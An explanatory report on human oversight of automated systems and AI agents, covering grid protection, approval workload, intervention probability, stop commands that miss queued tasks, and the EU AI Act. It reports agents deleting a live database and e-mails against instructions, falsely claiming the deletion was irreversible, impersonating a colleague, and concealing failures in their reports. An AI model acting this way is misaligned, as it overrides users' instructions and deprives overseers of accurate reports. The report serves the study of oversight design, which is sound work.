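In Spain, automatic protection helped to spread the disturbance. Overvoltage devices disconnect a power station to protect its equipment, but the panel found that some were set to trip below the voltage the rules required them to withstand, and some tripped without any delay. As generators disconnected, the grid's frequency fell, and automatic load shedding cut off customers to rebalance supply and demand. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that removing this demand raised the voltage again and led to more trips. EPRI says only that load shedding may have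 made the overvoltage worse. The load-shedding schemes worked as designed, but their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation.

Better settings would address part of this objection. The panel wants grid operators to check trip thresholds and minimum time delays, so that a brief rise in voltage does not disconnect a healthy plant. Automatic protection also did some good that day. The lines to France tripped when the Iberian grid fell out of step with the rest of Europe, which had no significant disturbance.

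Longer delays can prevent needless trips in some devices but make others too slow to help. The devices that adjust transformers' voltage wait before acting so that they don't respond to every small fluctuation. EPRI notes that the voltage in some places rose by more than 15 kilovolts in 30 seconds, which may have been too fast for these devices to respond.

Compulsory delays can also block urgent and legitimate actions. If very acidic water enters a treatment plant, a 15-minute hold on raising the caustic soda dose could let corrosive water reach customers. A plant can let a second person release the command early, or exempt changes that are always safe. For caustic soda, a lower dose is usually the safer direction. Neither direction was safer on Spain's grid, where operators disconnected reactors when the voltage was low and needed to reconnect them within minutes, so a hold on either action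 could have done harm.

Finally, the protection can be faulty. The 737 MAX software pushed the nose down because a false reading from one sensor indicated a dangerous angle. Designers can reduce this risk by comparing sensors, limiting the size of the automatic correction and giving people a way to switch it off. Each addition also needs testing. A simple device with a narrow task, such as a small pump, has fewer ways to fail, which is a good reason to use one where the process allows.

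### What is left for people to do

People can set the limits when they have days to think instead of seconds, and they need to revise those limits after smaller failures. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data by mistake. The firm fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. In Spain, Rouco found similar rapid voltage changes on 22 and 24 April, days before the blackout on the 28th. An engineer reviewing them would have had time to schedule more power stations for that day, which no one in the control room could do at 12:32.

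People also have to authorise exceptions, since any limit will sometimes block a legitimate action. An operator might need 300 ppm of caustic soda in a tank for two hours when the normal limit is 200 ppm. A second person can approve a temporary limit of 300 ppm, which the concentration cannot exceed even if both people are wrong. After two hours, the limit returns to 200 ppm.

Exceptions become dangerous when they use up the safety margin. Most of Europe limits its 400-kilovolt grid to 420 kilovolts, but Spain allowed 435. Some Spanish power stations only had to stay connected up to 435 kilovolts, so the grid could reach the voltage at which they were allowed to disconnect without leaving its permitted range.

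People still do most of the recovery work, and it takes much longer than the failure. Restoring the supply took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Several attempts to restart Spanish regions from their own power stations failed, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Some companies' telephone systems had also failed. The panel recommends realistic restart tests at least every three years and communications that work for 24 hours without the public network.

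At a water plant, someone has to decide which water to discard and when to start dosing again. The shutdown should stay in force until that person has found the cause. If it reset itself as soon as the concentration fell, the pump would restart with 11,100 still entered as the dose.

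## Human oversight of AI agents and AI controllers

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses a series of actions and carries them out through other software, for example by sending messages, editing files or changing settings. An AI controller adjusts physical equipment using a model that has learned from data. Their supervisors have the same job as a water plant operator, but they may have far more actions to watch, and the mistakes can be harder to recognise.

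### How industrial plants use AI

Much of the AI in industrial plants only gives advice. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners list established and potential uses, such as predicting when machines will need maintenance, spotting early signs of faults and recommending operating decisions. Operators can ignore bad advice, and a model that can only read plant data cannot change the equipment.

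Google first used AI to recommend cooling settings for its data centres, and operators applied them. In 2018 it announced that the AI was applying the settings itself. Every five minutes the AI received new sensor readings and chose its next instructions. The local control system checked these instructions against safety limits, and operators could take back control at any time.

An AI controller operated the valves of a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant by itself for 35 days in early 2022, according to the control-system maker Yokogawa, which ran the field test with the plant's owner, JSR.

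| What the AI does | Example | If nobody corrects a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Advises operators | Maintenance predictions | Nothing changes unless someone follows the advice |
| Changes setpoints within limits | Google's cooling system | The wrong setting takes effect but stays within the limits |
| Operates equipment directly | The distillation column | The wrong action takes effect unless another safeguard blocks it |

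Language models are still mostly used in business offices, sometimes on data exported from the plant. CISA and its partners write that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial systems, because they can invent plausible but false information. Suppliers are nevertheless offering agents to water utilities. Water Online's *Human-AI Integration Is Redefining Digital Water Management Operations* relays the supplier Xylem Vue's description of agents that coordinate business systems while people validate certain critical decisions. Coordinating business systems is very different from running a dosing pump, and a supplier's description is not evidence that the validation works.

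### What AI changes for the supervisor

An ordinary controller may adjust a pump thousands of times a day, but every adjustment follows a rule an engineer can read. An agent that acts every six seconds takes 600 actions an hour, and each could be of a different kind, so the supervisor can't judge them all by watching one trend on a screen.

The reasons for an agent's actions are also harder to check. Anyone with the pH reading, the setpoint and the formula can recalculate a pump's speed. An agent may explain itself in fluent prose, but that explanation needs checking too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which such explanations did not reflect what had driven the action, and in which agents' reports concealed failures.

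Agents' errors often look like competent work. Suppose an agent misreads a delivery note and concludes that the new caustic soda is half the usual strength. It doubles the dose and shows a correct calculation based on the wrong strength. A reviewer who checks only the arithmetic will approve the doubled dose.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Half of the errors occurred in the first 18 percent of the run, and they typically became visible much later. In 72 percent of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. A person might have found that evidence, but only by reading the log closely while the run still seemed to be going well. A language model did the classification. The sample contained only failed runs, so it does not show how often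 agents fail.

### Approving actions or watching them

If a person needs 30 seconds to review each action, reviewing 600 actions an hour takes five hours of work every hour. Approving every action in advance would therefore require five reviewers working at once without breaks. Covering those five posts around the clock takes 840 hours of work a week, or 21 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

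Five reviewers would still fall behind because requests arrive unevenly. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and widely varying review times, their queue grows without limit. With six reviewers, the average request waits about 18 seconds before review begins, and with seven, about five seconds. A single reviewer could read one action in five, or spend six seconds on each.

An automatic filter can reduce the work. Suppose six of the 600 actions are wrong, and a filter sends a reviewer 30 actions an hour, including 90 percent of the wrong ones. The reviews take 15 minutes. If the reviewer recognises 60 percent of the wrong actions they see, they stop 54 percent of all the wrong actions. Five equally good reviewers who read everything would stop 60 percent. The filter therefore saves nearly all the labour and stops almost as many wrong actions, provided that it does find 90 percent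 of them, which is difficult to establish when they look like normal work.

When a person supervises an agent instead of approving each action, the agent doesn't wait. If the agent takes 10 actions a minute and the supervisor needs 10 minutes to notice a wrong action and stop the agent, it will have taken another 100 actions. Some of these may depend on the mistake, in which case reversing only the original action is not enough.

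Prior approval is therefore best kept for infrequent actions that are hard to reverse, and supervision for frequent actions that people can easily undo. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) make a similar division for critical infrastructure in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*. They recommend approval for restoring service after a failure, because a mistake could do great harm, and supervision for steady operation. They accept full automation for balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds, if the design itself keeps the grid safe. In a crisis, they want people to set the AI's goals and limits.

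### How well people review AI actions

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people without professional software backgrounds. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. An AI model reviewed the actions for a second group. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

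People who approved each action let through about 40 percent of the actions that went too far. The AI reviewer let through about 46 percent, and the group with rules let through about 60 percent. Each person saw only 18 requests, so the 40 percent cannot be explained by fatigue from hundreds of requests. They may have misjudged the actions, or not minded them, since the simulation put none of their own money or files at risk. Trained operators might do better, but these results give little reason to expect a person who sees every request to stop nearly every bad one.

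The rules did little because most people used them to postpone the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the agent asked for their approval each time. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. The rules cut requests from 18 to about 11 per person, but did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them up.

People who face many more requests may stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a request to run a program called "setup" looks routine whatever the program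 contains. Because the analysis covers only reported problems, it does not measure what share of all users approve requests without looking.

Better screens might help when approval requests are uninformative. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment on a related problem, in which each action is acceptable by itself but the sequence is not. For example, an agent might be allowed to read customer records and to send e-mail, but not to e-mail the records to a stranger. Eighty volunteers each made 12 approval decisions using one of four screens. Two screens showed the same facts, but one listed past actions by time and the other linked them to their combined consequences. Comparing these two separates the effect of layout from the effect of more information.

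When Faas and colleagues changed the interface for the eight tutors in their field study, the tutors liked being able to filter which conversations to review and share cases with one another. But they remained unsure whether their feedback made any difference to the AI, a problem that rearranging the screen could not fix. The study examined the tutors' experience of the work and didn't measure how many errors they missed.

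### SecODD: oversight as a measurable probability

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, propose to measure whether a person could really step in when an AI agent is defending a computer network. Such an agent might disconnect an infected machine or freeze an account. The proposal borrows the concept of an operational design domain from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions in which a car may drive itself. For a security agent, the domain specifies which equipment it may act on, when it may act, how sensitive the data may be and which responses it may use.

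The central quantity is:

intervention probability = chance that a qualified person overrides the agent within the deadline

The probability depends on the time and on how much freedom the agent has at that moment. An organisation would estimate it from records of how fast staff acknowledge alerts, whether the override channel was working and who was on call. Kang and colleagues sort agents into three tiers:

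| Tier | What the agent may do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Propose actions | Ordinary AI governance |
| Reversible | Take actions that staff can undo within a set time | Risk assessment, logging, a working override and a rehearsed rollback |
| High-impact | Take actions such as revoking credentials | Formal authorisation, independent validation, and two people's approval for the most sensitive actions |

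An agent passes the oversight check if 95 percent of overrides arrive within the deadline and, in the top tier, two people have approved the action. If a rollback fails or takes too long in rehearsal, the agent loses its authority to act in the upper two tiers until staff have retested it. A low intervention probability also raises Kang and colleagues' score for assessing the responsibility of the organisation that deployed the agent.

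This is a better question than whether a human is "in the loop", because it includes the deadline. But the proposed records might make oversight look more effective than it is. If the override channel works 98 percent of the time, a qualified person responds by the deadline 90 percent of the time, and that person decides correctly 85 percent of the time, the chance of a correct override is about 75 percent. Acknowledgement logs can measure how quickly people respond, but someone can acknowledge an alert within seconds and still leave a harmful action in place.

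Drills with a known right answer would also measure the decision, but many are needed. To be 95 percent confident that the probability of success is at least 95 percent, an organisation needs 59 successful drills in a row. For a probability of 99 percent, it needs 299. It would also have to test nights separately, because a control room that performs well during the day may be nearly empty at 3 a.m. Restricting the agent to giving advice at night would prevent it from making a mistake that nobody corrects, but could also let a real attack continue until somebody woke up.

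Kang and colleagues have tried the method only on two written scenarios. In one, an agent mistakes an approved file transfer for ransomware and isolates an important server. The override and rollback checks both pass, but customers lose the service because nobody had told the agent about the transfer. In the other, a clock error makes many people's login codes fail, and the agent locks out legitimate users across the whole organisation. Staff hear of the lockout only after it happens, so the agent loses its authority to take high-impact actions. The scenarios show how an audit would work, but not whether organisations that use SecODD have fewer accidents.

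### Why a stop command must reach every task

An agent's tasks can still run after someone stops the agent, because it may have queued them, delegated them to another agent or scheduled them for the night. At 600 actions an hour, a two-minute queue holds 20 actions, which will still take effect unless the stop command also applies to the queue.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give an example in which an agent appears to have stopped. The controller gets confirmation of the cancellation, withdraws the agent's credentials and sees the program exit. But a remote queue has already accepted one of the agent's tasks, and another machine can still carry it out. Zhu and Wang propose blocking the agent's old authority at each place where an action would take effect, then accounting for every outstanding task. If information is missing, the system reports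 the result as indeterminate instead of assuming success. In their small test, an action the agent had already scheduled still went through after a cancellation alone, but not once the block was in place.

Two other experiments measured what happens after a cancellation:

- In *Nexus* (2026), the experimenters cancelled 12-step tasks after the third step. Tasks that checked for a cancellation before each step stopped at once. The others completed all 12 steps, although the system recorded them as cancelled.
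- In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), the experimenters interrupted a 30-second command. The software immediately reported it as aborted, but the command ran to the end and took effect in all three trials.

In either experiment, an operator who relied on the status message would have believed that the work had stopped. Better evidence comes from the equipment that receives the commands, such as the controller's setpoint or a valve's position.

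Pausing an agent for approval can fail in a similar way. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six software frameworks for building agents, five of which can ask for approval before an action. In all five, another action in the same step could take effect while the first was waiting for a decision. No reviewer could be fast enough to prevent this, because the second action finished before the software could accept an answer. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with live AI models. On a benchmark with more natural tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the problem may be rare in everyday use. Khan's solution is a separate gate that every action must pass before it takes effect. The gate works like an interlock that doesn't depend on the controller it protects, and it fails if an action can bypass it.

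Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, a column from November 2026, applies the same requirement to water utilities. In a plant, the stop must also leave the equipment in a safe state. If an agent has opened a drain valve and is due to close it ten minutes later, cancelling all its tasks leaves the valve open. Somebody has to decide in advance which tasks to cancel, which to finish and which to reverse.

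Operators also need options short of a full stop. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes several, including pausing the system, taking over for a while and temporarily changing a threshold. In Herrmann's scheme the system returns to normal by itself, so nobody has to remember to switch it back on, which the analyst at the grid coordinator MISO forgot to do in 2003. An automatic return suits a routine interruption, but not a shutdown after a chemical overdose.

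### A deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of a project run by Jason Lemkin, a software investor. By his public account, he had repeatedly told it not to change anything without permission. The agent then told him the deletion could not be undone. Lemkin tried the platform's rollback function anyway, and it restored the data.

The deletion was therefore reversible, and the agent was wrong about that too. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could recover in minutes. Supervisors need to know how to restore a system without asking the agent that damaged it. Lemkin's instruction also failed as a safeguard because it was only text for the model to follow. A database account without permission to delete would have blocked the command whatever the model did.

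Yan describes a similar case, in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting e-mails from her inbox and kept going when she told it to stop. Recovering such e-mails depends mainly on whether the agent moved them to a trash folder or erased them permanently.

Restoring an agent to its state before an error is often not enough. Wang and colleagues judged that it would have been sufficient in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In one run at a simulated company, an agent couldn't find a colleague called Alex Turner in the staff chat, so it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to somebody else and waited for a reply until the run ended. An administrator could quickly change the name back, but resetting the agent would have left the wrong name in the company's directory.

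### The 2025 guidance and Article 14

CISA and its partners, including agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, cover oversight and failsafes in their guidance. They advise plants to list every AI component, log its inputs and outputs, and set limits for safe behaviour. Where an AI changes the control logic, they recommend points at which a person must decide. They also advise plants to prepare for AI failures by planning how to bypass or replace the AI and return to ordinary automation or manual control.

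Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also remain aware of their tendency to trust it too much. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, high-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, meaning a part whose failure could endanger health, safety or property. An AI that controls a chemical dose could well qualify, but one that schedules office work would not.

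| | CISA and partners | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding once it applies |
| Human role | Take part in critical decisions and watch for abnormal behaviour | Understand, override and stop the system |
| If the AI fails | Return to ordinary automation or manual control | Bring the system to a halt in a safe state |
| Time allowed for a person to respond | No figure | No figure |
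| Start date for critical infrastructure | Published December 2025 | 2 December 2027 |

Article 14 was due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026. An amendment postponing it came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists critical infrastructure among the systems that now have until 2 December 2027. AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, has until 2 August 2028, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

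Neither text specifies how quickly a person must be able to respond. A single figure would make little sense for both a tank that takes 51 minutes to become harmful and one that takes 51 seconds, but neither text gives a way to calculate the right figure for each plant. The owner of the 51-second tank could appoint a trained overseer, provide a stop button and appear to comply, although nobody could press the button in time. A regulator could reply that this does not meet Article 14's requirement for effective oversight, but would first have to work out the intervention window.

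CISA and its partners also advise plants to limit an AI's direct control of equipment when no person is in the loop. Adding a person may be the wrong remedy for a fast process, because the approval could come too late. A fixed limit on the AI's commands, which CISA and its partners also recommend, would be safer. The AI Act does not prohibit fully automated operation, according to Sharma and Pursiainen, so it leaves room for using fixed limits instead of human approval.

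### Whether human oversight is still workable

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies now build and use agents makes effective oversight harder. Users have to do their own work while checking plans, commands and results that arrive faster than they can read. The longer users rely on an agent, the more they lose the skills they need to judge it. Careless approval may also make later agents worse. If developers use people's approvals as training data, each bad action that a tired reviewer approves becomes an example of correct behavior for the next model.

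The review studies support part of this argument. People approved many excessive actions even when they had few requests to read, and some switched off the requests. The evidence on lost skills is less direct, since much of it comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Mitchell and colleagues still support human oversight, but want agents to pause at important points so that people have to think. They also want employers to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and give them practice at the underlying work.

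Gaube and colleagues are more hopeful, though they agree that oversight easily fails and is sometimes impossible. They divide it among people who intervene in single actions as they happen, people who look for patterns over days or weeks and change the system, and people who enforce the rules. Someone who is too slow to correct one action may still be able to prevent similar ones later.

A calculation supports their approach for repeated errors. Suppose one reviewer reads a random fifth of the 600 actions an hour and recognises 60 percent of the errors they see. If the agent makes the same mistake six times an hour, the reviewer has a 54 percent chance of finding it in the first hour and a 90 percent chance within three hours, and can then have the fault fixed. For an error that happens only once, the chance is 12 percent, and the harm may be done before the review.

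Critics of human oversight also have to show that the alternative is better. In Yan's study, the AI reviewer let excessive actions through slightly more often than the people did. An AI reviewer can keep up with 600 actions an hour without getting tired, but it may share blind spots with the agent it checks, especially if both use the same model. Fixed limits avoid that problem, but they only stop actions that someone thought to forbid. Sharma and Pursiainen add that people are better than AI at making sense of situations nobody planned for, although stress and too much information impair their judgement.

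Herrmann suggests that if people repeatedly have to correct an AI, the organisation should reconfigure or replace it instead of asking them to watch more closely. Measuring how well people oversee an AI that rarely needs correcting would take a trial lasting months. Trained operators would supervise a mostly reliable agent while researchers occasionally planted an error and recorded whether anyone stopped it in time.
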